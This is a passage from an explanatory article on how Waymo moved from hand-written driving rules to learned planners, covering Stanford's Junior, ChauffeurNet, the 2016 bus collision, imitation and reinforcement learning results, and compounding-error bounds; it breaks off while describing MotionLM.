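# Waymo's move from hand-written driving rules to a learned driver, and whether other robots can follow the same path

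## What changes when a driving system is learned instead of programmed

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By August 2026 its cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Engineers wrote much of the early system's behaviour by hand, but large neural networks now produce the path each car follows. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly correcting the network's errors on examples.

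In the older kind of system, called an engineered stack, people write the rules, search procedures and cost functions (formulas that score possible paths) that choose the vehicle's behaviour. An engineered stack may also use neural networks for tasks such as spotting pedestrians. In the newer kind, called a learned driver, trained networks produce the planned path.

Whether a company must build a programmed driving system before it can build a learned one matters to Waymo's rivals and to anyone building another kind of robot. Others may be able to match Waymo's long head start only by taking the same slow route. Or advances in AI may have opened what Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) calls "a new track that lets newer rivals hit the road faster".

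### One van, two kinds of software

A delivery van is double-parked on a two-way street, blocking most of one lane. To get past it, the driver of a car coming up behind, whether a person or software, has to notice the van, work out that it isn't about to move, check for oncoming traffic, then cross the centre line and return to the lane.

Waymo (2020) reduced driving to four questions: "Where am I?", "What's around me?", "What will happen next?" and "What should I do?" Engineers traditionally gave each question its own software. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a layout with five parts. Localisation places the car on a map. Perception finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, planning picks a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and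 braking.

Junior is a well-documented example of a car with hand-written driving software. It was a modified Volkswagen Passat that Stanford University entered in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars in mock city traffic run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Dmitri Dolgov, now Waymo's co-chief executive, was one of its developers. The paper *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) describes the software in enough detail to trace how it drove the car.

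Junior detected obstacles by comparing the distances that neighbouring laser beams returned. Where these differed from the pattern for flat ground by more than a set threshold, it marked an obstacle. To find moving objects, it compared two scans taken at slightly different moments. It had no category for vans, so a parked van, which shows no change between scans, would count as part of the scenery. Junior had almost no separate prediction stage. It estimated how fast other vehicles were travelling, and at merges it used a threshold on speed and distance to determine whether it had to wait.

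The planner then generated several possible paths, one along the lane centre and others shifted sideways, and scored each by its travel time plus the estimated time for the remaining route. It assigned infinite time to any blocked path. If a shifted path cleared the van, Junior took it. If none did, the car waited for a timeout, after which a state machine (a fixed list of driving modes with rules for switching between them) could put it into CROSS_DIVIDER mode, which let it cross the yellow line once it had stopped and waited for oncoming traffic. If the opposite lane was blocked too, Junior was programmed to make a U-turn and change its map. A sensor reading took about 300 milliseconds to affect the steering, throttle and brakes.

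An engineer had to think of each of those steps beforehand, and a real city adds more, such as working out whether the van is parked or only waiting for a light. Cruise, a driverless-car company that General Motors bought in 2016, used a neural network to decide this. According to VentureBeat, the network used cues such as the vehicle's distance from the road edge, its brake and hazard lights and whether it was a delivery truck. The car's path around the vehicle was then planned with a more conventional method called model predictive control, which uses a model of how a system behaves to work out the best action at each step.

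At Waymo, *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) replaced the planner with a neural network. Perception software still found other vehicles and drew each as a box on an overhead picture of the street, 80 metres on a side, that also showed the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits and intended route. From these pictures, the network produced ten future positions for the car, a fifth of a second apart, and separate control software did the steering. A companion network learned to forecast where other road users would go, but no hand-written rule connected its forecast to the car's path.

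This planner has no equivalent of CROSS_DIVIDER. In simulated tests with a parked car on an undivided two-way street, the best version of the network steered round the car and returned to the middle of the lane. It still hit the car in 10% of the runs, though some approaches were too fast for any driver to manage. The network learned the manoeuvre from about 60 days of recorded expert driving, with some artificial variations, and from extra penalties the researchers attached to collisions and leaving the road.

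### What "deterministic" leaves out

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) attributes the predictability of older systems partly to "deterministic rules", and the word has stuck to engineered stacks generally. It is a loose fit. Junior used probabilities in many places. It tracked other vehicles with a particle filter, which maintains a crowd of guesses about an object's position, size and speed and discards those that new measurements contradict. Implementations usually draw the guesses at random. Its route planner calculated the cost V of reaching the goal from each point x on the map with this rule:

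V(x) ← min over u of [ c(x, u) + Σ p(y | x, u) · V(y) ]

Here u is an action such as changing lane, c is the action's immediate cost (mostly time), and p(y | x, u) is the probability that the action takes the car from x to y. The sum runs over every y where the car might end up. Junior might assign a probability as low as 10% to completing a lane change at a given spot, so it changed lanes early instead of relying on a later gap. The engineers also added a time penalty to left turns across traffic to account for the risk.

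A trained network is a long calculation with fixed numbers, and it can return the same output every time it gets the same input. ChauffeurNet's network assigned probabilities to the car's possible next positions. Bansal and colleagues always took the most likely one, although they could have drawn one at random according to those probabilities. Chatbots seem less consistent because they usually do draw at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a language model that always picks the most likely next piece of text is deterministic in theory. The programmer Simon Willison, summarising that work, attributes the variation that remains in practice mainly to changing load on the servers.

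So it is more useful to ask who specifies a driving system's behaviour. If Junior passed vans too closely, an engineer could raise a penalty or rewrite a mode. With a learned planner, the engineer changes the training instead. Niendorf and Agon (2021) describe an example from Woven Planet, a Toyota company, in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*. An early version of their planner crossed the lane boundary in turns and left the road. They suspected that the training data contained too few turns, added more, and the car then stayed in its lane. They also kept a thin layer of hand-written rules on top, including one that made the car stop a minimum distance from a red light.

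Learning is attractive because people can't write down everything a good driver takes into account. Before a hand-built planner can respond specifically to a ball in the road, a perception engineer has to decide that "ball" is a type of object worth detecting. "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer," Dolgov told Understanding AI for *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. With a learned system, though, engineers can no longer find out what the car will do by reading the code, so they have to test it.

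### Learned parts, end-to-end training and monolithic models

People often confuse these three things when they argue about self-driving. A system has learned parts if training produced some of its components, which is a weak condition. Waymo (2021) already said that every major part of its software, including planning, used machine learning, but those parts could have been trained separately or together, with any amount of hand-written code between them.

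In end-to-end training, the system's parts learn together from its driving decisions. Training compares each decision with a better one and sends the error back through every learned part, adjusting each of them. Suppose the car passes the van too closely. If engineers train the parts separately, the correction adjusts only the planner. With end-to-end training, it also adjusts the perception network, which may start passing on a detail that no engineer thought to request, such as the van's door being ajar.

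A monolithic model is a single network that turns sensor data into a path or controls, with no part in between that anyone can check separately. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites PilotNet as the standard early example. In 2016, PilotNet steered a car on real roads using a front camera.

| System | Learned parts | Trained end to end | Monolithic |
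|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Not in its driving decisions | No | No |
| Cruise's double-parking software | Yes | Not as VentureBeat described it | No |
| ChauffeurNet | Yes, including the planner | No, perception was separate | No |
| Waymo's current system | Yes | Yes | No |
| PilotNet | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "end-to-end", which many people use to mean monolithic. Axios describes end-to-end networks as ones that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Guan and colleagues call the term overloaded, and they deliberately include systems that keep explicit lanes and objects, provided that training organises everything around the final driving plan. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo agrees that "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." The distinction matters in practice because engineers look at the parts in between when something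 goes wrong. Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida, in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, that finding the fault in an end-to-end system becomes "just short of impossible". Keeping some intermediate structure that engineers can inspect is one response, though it helps only if people can interpret what they find.

### Training and testing

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent approaches to end-to-end driving. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what an expert did in recorded situations. In the van example, engineers would collect recordings of people driving round double-parked vehicles and adjust the network until its path resembles theirs. Imitation remains the dominant method in the research Guan and colleagues surveyed because such recordings are plentiful.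 Its known weakness is that small errors carry the car into situations the expert never got into, where the errors compound.

Reinforcement learning lets the system act and then rewards or penalises the results. The car tries to pass the van thousands of times, nearly always in simulation, where a crash hurts no one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this kind of training. People still have to choose the rewards. If progress counts for too much, the car pulls out into oncoming traffic to pass the van. It may never pull out at all if avoiding collisions outweighs everything else.

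Driving systems can also be tested in two ways. An open-loop test compares the system's output with a recording, which stays the same whatever path the system proposes. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next. Bansal and colleagues found that the two tests can rank systems in opposite orders. On 10,000 recorded examples, a network trained only to imitate an expert driver came closer to the expert's path than their full model did, but the full model drove far better when the networks controlled a simulated car.

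"Closed-loop" has a looser and a stricter sense. In some of Bansal and colleagues' tests, which were closed-loop in the looser sense, the simulated car moved freely while all the other traffic repeated its recorded movements. Waymo now wants the surrounding traffic to react too, and compares plain replay to stepping into a video. In the van example, a real oncoming driver who sees the car edging out may slow down to let it through, but a replayed one will keep coming at the recorded speed.

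### Who is responsible for the driving

To specify whether a human still has to watch the road, the industry uses a separate set of six levels. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, defines them in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Levels 0 to 2 are driver support and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, according to The Robot Report. At Level 2, the software controls steering and speed together, but a person monitors the road and must be ready to intervene immediately. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged. A Level 3 system can still ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, must be able to bring the car to safety without a person's help. It works only within its operating domain, which is the roads, speeds and weather in which it is allowed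 to drive. Level 5 removes those limits.

If a Level 2 system pulls out around a van at the wrong moment, the supervising driver brakes. The recording then contains the driver's intervention, so nobody learns how the software would have recovered. Waymo argues that cars driving alone meet situations that supervising humans resolve without noticing, and it calls the idea of turning driver assistance into full autonomy through gradual improvement "a false summit". As Axios noted, Waymo benefits if people believe this, because rivals would then have to meet a standard that Waymo's head start helps it meet.

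### Four premises

Waymo's history suggests a staged path in which developers deploy an engineered system, use it to gather data and expertise, train a learned system to replace it, and then improve the replacement from its own experience. Recommending this path to other robot builders relies on four premises.

1. An engineered system could be deployed before a learned one could. This is partly a matter of dates. Google's project started well before the modern boom in deep learning, when hand-written planning was the obvious way to get a car through traffic. A company starting in 2026 has other options.

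2. Deploying the engineered system produced data and expertise that were not available more cheaply. Waymo's 2025 account makes a strong claim here: no amount of simulation, manual driving or operation with a test driver can stand in for what its cars meet when they are fully in charge. But the same account adds that Waymo historically relied heavily on manual driving data. Collecting that takes people and cars with sensors, and no engineered driver at all, so the source of each kind of data matters.

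3. The learned successor needed that data and expertise, and surpassed the system it replaced. A company may use what it already has without strictly needing it, so evidence of use is not enough. The old system's safety record is a separate matter again. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yoshida that a Waymo robotaxi built on end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that safety data carries over to it would be suspect. Data can be useful for training a new driver without proving that the new driver is safe.

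4. Other robots are in a similar position. A warehouse arm or an excavator would need an engineered version good enough to put to work, and the work would have to leave behind records that a learned successor could use. Cars also have an advantage that not every robot shares. People already do the same job through the same controls, so a company can record expert driving by fitting sensors to an ordinary car. Nobody folds laundry through a robot's controls unless a company sets that up on purpose.

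## The engineered driver and what it left behind, 2009 to 2020

Google's self-driving project started with people who had built cars for the DARPA contests. Sebastian Thrun had led the Stanford team behind Junior, which came second in the 2007 Urban Challenge. Chris Urmson had been technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that won. According to *Google robocar breakthrough*, a blog post from October 2010, 15 other engineers worked with them. Dolgov, who had written part of Junior's planner, was there from the beginning.

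Dolgov already knew some of the ways hand-written driving goes wrong, because Junior had lost time by doing exactly what its programmers had written. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dmitri Dolgov* (2020), he recalled that Junior didn't plan a route to its next checkpoint until it had reached the current one. Many of the contest's missions finished on the same oval of road, and by the time Junior reached the checkpoint there, it was too late to change lanes for the exit, so it drove an extra lap. Dolgov had also read the rules to mean that cars must reverse out of parking spaces, so Junior reversed even when the way ahead was clear, while the Carnegie Mellon car drove straight out.

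### From ten routes to a public service

In 2009, the group at Google set out to drive 100,000 miles autonomously, far more than anyone had before, and to complete ten 100-mile routes without human intervention. The engineers chose difficult routes. One covered the freeways and bridges of the San Francisco Bay Area, and others included mountain roads around Lake Tahoe and dense city streets.

The cars had finished all ten by the end of 2010, according to *Sacha Arnoud, Director of Engineering, Waymo*, a 2018 MIT lecture by Waymo's head of perception. Carnegie Mellon (2010) reported in October 2010 that the project had driven more than 1,000 miles with no human intervention and more than 140,000 with only slight human help, using eight cars.

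That took less than two years, and a driverless service open to the public took another ten. Arnoud told the MIT students that "when you're 90% done, you still have 90% to go." A route counted as complete after a single clean run, which doesn't show how often the car would have failed on the same roads.

For the first couple of years after the ten routes, the team worked on a driver-assistance system for freeways, which Dolgov places at about Level 3. They dropped it around 2013. By then, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, they had concluded that building driver assistance was fundamentally different from building a car that needs no driver. Dropping it meant that Google had to pay for its own cars and test drivers to collect recordings, which a company that sells driver assistance can collect from its customers' cars.

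In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype that had no steering wheel or pedals. The team made that trip only a few times, on a fixed route. Google turned the project into a separate company, Waymo, around the end of 2016. Waymo began regular driverless trips in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, in the autumn of 2017. The cars covered 100 miles on the first day, though on many trips someone sat in the driver's seat without being able to take over. Waymo opened a paid ride service in the area in 2018, began offering driverless rides to a group of early users in 2019, and opened the driverless rides to the public on 8 October 2020.

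The cars were minivans carrying the fourth generation of Waymo's self-driving hardware, which combined cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Dolgov considered this hardware good enough to drive day and night with nobody at the wheel, but Waymo designed the fifth generation to be cheaper to make and usable in many more places. The cars could also send requests for help to remote employees, who could, for example, confirm the software's reading of a confusing accident scene or add context. The employees didn't steer, and the onboard software made every safety-critical or time-critical decision.

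### Learned perception, hand-written planning

The project used machine learning from the start, but mostly to perceive the car's surroundings. *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024) describes early methods, such as decision trees and computer vision, that relied on hand-designed features. Convolutional neural networks, which are good at finding patterns in images, became useful around 2012 and 2013, and the team applied them to data from cameras, lidar and radar. Trying them outside perception brought what Dolgov calls "interesting but limited success". He credits the later spread of learning into prediction and planning largely to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017.

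By 2018, according to Arnoud, learned networks could pick out patches of snow, draw boxes around traffic cones and tell whether a school bus had its lights flashing. Others followed objects over time, which helps distinguish a pedestrian crossing the road from a person riding on the back of a truck. The results passed to the planner through a fixed software layer, which let engineers test perception and planning separately. For instance, they could give the planner a simulated scene containing the kinds of mistakes perception typically made.

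Traffic lights show where the learning stopped. A network found the light and identified its colour, but engineers wrote the rule that red means stop, either as a constraint that no path could break or as a penalty on paths that broke it. A learned model predicted whether another driver would stop, based on subtle cues in how that driver and everyone else in the scene were moving.

In 2020, Dolgov said that every part of the system, including decision-making, now relied heavily on machine learning. Waymo hasn't published a full account of the minivans' planner, so it is unclear how much of their planning was still hand-written when the public service opened. Dragomir Anguelov, Waymo's head of research, had argued for combining learned models with human knowledge in a 2019 MIT lecture, *Taming the Long Tail of Autonomous Driving Challenges*. He wanted to use human knowledge in rare situations,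 where the models had few examples to learn from and still made mistakes.

### Sandbags and a bus

Anguelov also explained a compact form of engineered planning, although he was using it to control simulated road users rather than Waymo's own car. The program scores possible paths with attractors, which favour staying near the intended route, and repellers, which penalise getting close to other vehicles. With a term for comfort added, a stripped-down version looks like this:

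cost(path) = a · (distance from the intended route) + b · (closeness to other objects) + c · (harshness of steering and braking)

The program searches for the path with the lowest total. Engineers can set the weights a, b and c themselves or fit them to recorded driving. Raising b turns a pushy driver into a timid one. Anguelov said that such a model typically has a few dozen weights at most, compared with tens of millions in a neural network that imitates drivers. Having so few weights makes it easier to get reasonable behaviour from very few examples.

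An accident in Mountain View, California, on 14 February 2016 shows what such a planner has to take into account. A Google Lexus was preparing to turn right when its sensors detected sandbags by a drain at the junction. The German broadcaster DW reported that the lane was wide enough for some cars to turn while others went straight on, so the Lexus could get past the sandbags by moving left within the lane. A bus was coming up from behind on that side.

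Google didn't publish the calculation, but the formula above gives the general idea. The sandbags added a penalty for going straight ahead, and the planned turn added one for staying put. The penalty for moving left depended on what the bus would do. The software predicted that the bus would yield, according to IndustryWeek's *Google Racks Up Its First Self-Driving Accident*. The Lexus pulled out at 2 mph and hit the side of the bus, which was travelling at 15 mph. Nobody was hurt. The test driver had also expected the bus to yield and so hadn't taken over.

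Fortune (2016) counted 18 accidents in 1.45 million autonomous miles up to that month, and this accident was the first for which Google bore any blame. Google then changed the software so that its cars would treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other traffic, according to a company report quoted in Business Insider's *Google's self-driving cars learned an important lesson about driving near buses* (2016).

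The change is sensible, but it is likely to need more exceptions. A bus standing at a stop with its doors open isn't about to move. A school bus needs extra care because children may run out from behind it, and Google had been working on detecting school buses separately. A car programmed to assume that large vehicles won't yield may wait a long time to merge in front of a lorry whose driver would let it in. An engineer who adds a condition for each of these cases also has to check that it doesn't interfere with the others.

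Dolgov described this kind of tuning as sliding along a curve. Engineers can make a car more cautious or more assertive, but gaining one means losing some of the other unless they improve the car's underlying abilities. Anguelov compared the older way of building software to making a product with hand tools. Engineers get something reasonable fairly quickly, but each new discovery means reworking what they have already built, and this gets harder as the product becomes more complicated. He said machine learning is more like building a factory, which takes longer to set up but then lets engineers use new examples to produce an improved model. He also pointed out that every new city adds local habits, such as the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of the oncoming traffic as the light goes green.

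Anguelov is a machine-learning researcher, so his preference for that approach is unsurprising, and Waymo hasn't published figures on what its planner cost to maintain. The partly engineered system did carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The growing number of exceptions was a good reason for Waymo to start using machine learning for driving behavior, which it was already doing by 2018, but it doesn't prove that the older approach had reached its limit.

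### What eleven years produced

Waymo could replace the planner and keep nearly everything it had built or collected around it. The table lists what the project produced in this period and whether Google could have got each item without self-driving software, by paying people to drive cars fitted with sensors. The mileages up to January 2016 come from a monthly report by Google (2016), and the later ones from Arnoud's and Anguelov's lectures.

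| Product | Scale or date | Could people driving cars with sensors have produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of human driving | 988,925 miles by January 2016 | Yes |
| Recordings of the software driving | 1,419,672 miles by January 2016; 4 million by November 2017; 10 million by early 2019 | No |
| Labelled sensor data | Often millions of examples for one network | Yes |
| Detailed maps | In use by October 2010 | Yes |
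| Simulator | 2.5 billion simulated miles in 2017 | Mostly, but it needs driving software to test |
| Measures of good driving | Developed throughout, and tested in service from 2018 | Partly |
| Catalogue of rare events | Gathered in more than 25 cities by 2020 | Mostly |
| Safety procedures for empty cars | In regular use from autumn 2017 | No |
| Trained staff | About a dozen people in 2009, many more later | Partly |

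People drove about two of every five miles in the self-driving project up to January 2016. They also did the driving for the early maps (The Next Web, 2010). These maps recorded where the road was and how its intersections connected, so the car's computer didn't have to work this out on arrival.

The labelled data has an even weaker connection to the engineered driver. Before Waymo, Arnoud had led a project that used neural networks to read house numbers in Google's Street View photographs. The project had a system in production in 2012, trained on several billion labels, and Google's researchers applied related methods to the car. Labels can also come easily from recordings of traffic, whoever was driving. Anguelov explained that a program can find out what a pedestrian did next by checking the following few seconds of the recording.

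The same is mostly true of rare events. Waymo's cars came across a cyclist carrying a stop sign, pedestrians dressed as dinosaurs and a riderless motorcycle travelling at 70 mph. Any car with cameras would have recorded them. Waymo's staff could also stage events that the cars hadn't met on public roads, using a 90-acre test site on a former air force base in California. In one test, people dropped boxes in front of the car while a vehicle on the other side stopped it from swerving. The bus collision was different because it resulted from the Google car's own behaviour and the bus driver's guess about what the car would do, and a human driver might have pulled out differently or not pulled out at all.

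The simulator, called Carcraft, ran 25,000 virtual cars around the clock in Google's data centres. It could replay a recorded drive with a new version of the software, then change the speed of another car or add a pedestrian. It could also use recordings of human driving. A test driver was driving a Waymo vehicle on a 45 mph road in Phoenix when a woman cycling on the pavement fell into its path, and the driver steered and braked to avoid her. Engineers then simulated the same event with the software driving and found that it would have reacted in the same way.

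Recordings of the software driving capture its own mistakes and other people's reactions to the way it drives, which recordings of human drivers can't. Some of this data goes out of date as the software changes. Any software that could control the car safely enough for testing would have produced such recordings, with or without hand-written rules, but in 2009 Google had no learned planner that could do this. Convolutional networks were still three or four years from being useful even for perception.

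The engineered driver also left behind knowledge of how to run a driverless service. In Scale AI's *Data-Driven AI for Autonomous Vehicles With Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* (2021), Dolgov said that evaluating an autonomous car is in many ways as hard as building one. Preparing the first release can take up an entire engineering team. In Phoenix, Waymo learned to make releases routine and to operate empty cars day and night.

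Some of what it learned there was more mundane. The software once chose a drop-off point because it was nearest to the passenger's pin on the map, and the passenger had to walk around a row of cacti in 110-degree heat (43°C). A taxi firm using the same app could have discovered this problem with human drivers, but it couldn't have learned how to decide when a car is ready to go out empty, or what to do when an empty car needs help.

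Dolgov still rates this kind of knowledge highly. He told the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that a model's architecture matters, but that a lot depends on metrics, evaluation, training methods and data. Waymo has had longer than its rivals to build these up, so he has an interest in making that argument. His evidence in 2021 was San Francisco, where Waymo stepped up testing of its newest cars and began offering rides to selected members of the public in the same year. But those cars also had new hardware and software, and Waymo had been testing in the city on and off since 2009, so it's hard to tell how much its experience in Phoenix sped things up.

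## Teaching the planner from driving logs, 2018 to 2022

Boris Sofman spent five years at Waymo, where he led the self-driving truck programme, and later co-founded Bedrock Robotics, which automates construction machines. In 8VC's *Boris Sofman (Bedrock Robotics) & Malhar Patel (Applied Intuition) Fireside Chat*, he says Waymo made "a decision to aggressively shift from engineered systems" in 2019 or 2020. By engineered systems he means rules, heuristics (rules of thumb) and search. The shift mattered most for the car's behaviour, because perception already used deep learning.

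Sofman says the old system in suburban Phoenix was safer than human drivers "by a good margin", although he gives no figures. He recalls that it covered up to 100 square miles. But it was brittle, and when engineers fixed one problem, another would appear. If his dates are right, Waymo may have opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020 with driving software it had already decided to replace.

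### Three accounts of one change

Dolgov ties the change to the fifth generation of Waymo's system. He said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that the fourth-generation minivans used many small models, and that Waymo then made a "big bet on AI" and built the fifth generation around it. He called this a "big discontinuous jump". Waymo collected data across the United States and chose some of the hardest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix for the new cars.

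Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo started with many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turns green, and gradually moved to fewer, larger ones.

These accounts are compatible because Sofman is describing a decision, Dolgov the first cars to reflect it, and Thirumalai the number of models over Waymo's whole history. A decision in 2019 or 2020 also fits with the newer cars carrying selected members of the public in San Francisco in 2021.

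Dolgov and Sofman have each described the change as gradual too. Dolgov used the phrases "iterative learning and evolution" and "discontinuous jump" in the same interview. Sofman, while still at Waymo, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the role of machine learning was "increasing over time", including in behaviour. None of the three says when a learned planner first drove a paying passenger. They also have their own reasons for telling the story as they do. Sofman's new company relies on the learned approach, and Thirumalai was arguing that rivals can't take a shortcut, an argument that a long, gradual history supports.

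Sofman explained Waymo's change of course on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that heuristics and search produce "an almost deceptive amount of progress" before progress slows. Waymo had driven tens of millions of miles by then and was trying to add new kinds of roads without getting worse on the old ones, which people could no longer manage by hand. Learned models could also carry over to a different vehicle. Almost every model on Waymo's trucks started out as the latest car model, and cars supplied 85% of the data that one truck model used to predict what other vehicles would do.

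He also told 8VC that you could argue Waymo "almost started too early", since it had to wait until the newer methods became feasible. If so, Waymo spent part of its decade of hand-engineering waiting rather than preparing, and a company starting today could skip that part.

The papers Waymo's researchers published throughout this period show what learned planners and predictors could do at each date, but not what was running in the passenger cars.

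### ChauffeurNet and the limits of copying

Bansal and colleagues built five versions of ChauffeurNet, their 2018 planning network, adding one element at a time. Comparing them shows where plain imitation fell short.

The first version only copied expert drivers. The paper gives the number of examples as 30 million in its abstract and 26 million in its description of the data. In simulation, this version stopped at stop signs and red lights and followed lanes well. But in tests with a parked car, it hit the car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. When placed off-centre and at the wrong angle before a curve, it did not recover in any of the 20 tests.

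Even the first version needed a fix, because the network could learn the wrong cue from the recordings. An expert slows down before a stop sign, so a network given the car's recent movements may learn to stop whenever the car is already slowing. This works on recordings, but when the network is driving, nobody has started to brake, so it never stops. The researchers hid the car's past movements in half of the examples, which forced the network to rely on the sign.

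For the second version, the researchers added synthetic mistakes. They took a recorded drive, shifted the car's position at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, and turned it by up to 60 degrees. Then they fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the new position, to the original end. This gave the network examples of getting back on course, which careful drivers rarely provide. Each synthetic example counted for a tenth as much as a real one, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

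Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road. The researchers kept these on purpose, because the third version added penalties for exactly those outcomes. If the space the network expected its car to occupy overlapped with another vehicle, training pushed it away. Put simply, the network now tried to minimise this total:

loss = w · (differences from the expert) + (penalties for collisions, leaving the road and other errors)

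In the third version, w was 1. In the fourth, it was 0.5, so copying mattered less. In the fifth, w was randomly 0 or 1 for each example, so the network learned from the penalties alone about half the time.

Only the fifth version reduced collisions with the parked car to 10%. The fourth and fifth both recovered from every bad starting position before the curve, while the second and third recovered reliably only at lower speeds. The fourth did better than the fifth when coming up fast behind a slow car, because the fifth sometimes tried to pass and grazed the left edge of the road.

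The researchers then replaced the existing planner in a real Waymo car with the fifth version. Anguelov showed it driving at the former air force base on a road it had never seen. In another of his examples, it overran a turn because its picture of the road didn't extend far enough ahead, and it also struggled with a U-turn. Bansal and colleagues wrote that the model was "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches". So in late 2018, perhaps a year before the decision Sofman describes, Waymo's researchers still rated conventional planning above their learned planner.

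### Why small errors grow

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how badly an imitator's small errors can compound. (Ross later joined Waymo, as Anguelov mentioned in 2019.)

Suppose a network makes T decisions in a row. At each step, it makes a mistake with probability e while the car is in the kind of situation the expert recorded. Each bad step adds one to the total error.

If the car recovers immediately from every mistake, the expected added cost is e for each of the T steps, or eT. Now suppose that it never recovers, because the first mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went and every later decision is bad too. A mistake at the first step then spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected added cost is at most

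e · T + e · (T − 1) + … + e · 1 = e · T(T + 1)/2

This grows with the square of T. Ross and Bagnell's bound has the simpler and slightly looser form eT².

For example, if a network makes five decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong, then T is 100 and e is 0.001 for a 20-second drive. The expected number of bad steps is 0.1 if the car recovers immediately and up to about 5 if it never recovers, while the looser bound is 10. Doubling the drive to 40 seconds doubles the expected number with recovery to 0.2, but quadruples the maximum without recovery to about 20 and the looser bound to 40.

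This bound is a worst case. A car that is ten centimetres off-centre is still in a situation that the recordings cover, and most small mistakes on real roads don't ruin everything that follows. On long drives, the bound eventually exceeds the total number of steps and is no longer informative. How much errors compound depends on whether the network can recover from them. ChauffeurNet taught recovery with synthetic mistakes. Another way is to let the network drive during training, so that it has to deal with the results of its own errors.

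### Adding rewards for the hard cases

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. They had more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, which they cut into ten-second segments. Their network copied the experts and also drove through the segments in simulation. It learned to maximise

(expected total reward) + λ · (a score for how probable it makes the expert's actions)

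where λ sets how much imitation counts. The reward was very simple. It was zero as long as the car stayed at least a metre from other vehicles and at least a metre inside the road edge, and it became negative when the car got closer. It didn't cover comfort, traffic rules or getting to the destination. The researchers left those to imitation.

Most driving is uneventful, so an average over all of it can hide how a planner performs in dangerous situations. To find the hard segments, the researchers trained a separate model to predict whether one of Waymo's internal planners would crash or nearly crash if it drove a segment again in simulation. They trained this model on about 86,000 human-labelled examples. Waymo's existing driving software therefore helped train a possible successor by identifying difficult situations, but the driving that the network copied came from people.

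The table gives results for networks trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure means the car hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, full test set | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
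| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, combining imitation with reinforcement learning led to 38% fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods. In one segment, a pedestrian got out of a double-parked car. The network trained only to imitate hit the pedestrian, while the one trained with both methods left enough room. The network trained only with reinforcement learning drove unpleasantly, swerving and accelerating abruptly. In one case it slowed down in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind.

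Across the full test set, however, the combined network failed more often than the one trained by imitation in simulation. It also covered only 88% of the distance that the human drivers did, so some of its safety may have come from driving more cautiously. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car travel significantly farther without making it much less safe, while a large one made it perform worse.

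The simulator also complicates the comparison because the other traffic only replayed its recorded movements, so it could run into a network that drove more slowly than the human had. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined network and found that 15 were collisions of this general kind, compared with 6 of 40 for imitation in simulation. A real driver would have braked in at least some of those cases, so the combined network may be better than its failure rates suggest. But 7 of its 40 failures came from straying into another lane or merging badly, and the imitation network had none of those.

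### Forecasting traffic like a language

Engineers need a model of how road users respond to one another in order to simulate traffic that reacts. A planner also needs such a model to predict whether an oncoming driver will let the car pass a double-parked van. Many earlier predictors forecast each road user separately, and some, including Waymo's MultiPath, started from a fixed set of typical paths. Separate forecasts can each be plausible but contradict each other, for instance by putting a turning car and a crossing cyclist in the same place at the same time.

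Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, handled this by borrowing the method behind chatbots. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, usually a word or part of a word, based on the text so far. MotionLM chooses movements instead of words, and it works like this:

1. One part of the network, which follows the design of an earlier Waymo predictor called Wayformer, takes in the lanes, the traffic lights and the recent movements of everyone nearby.

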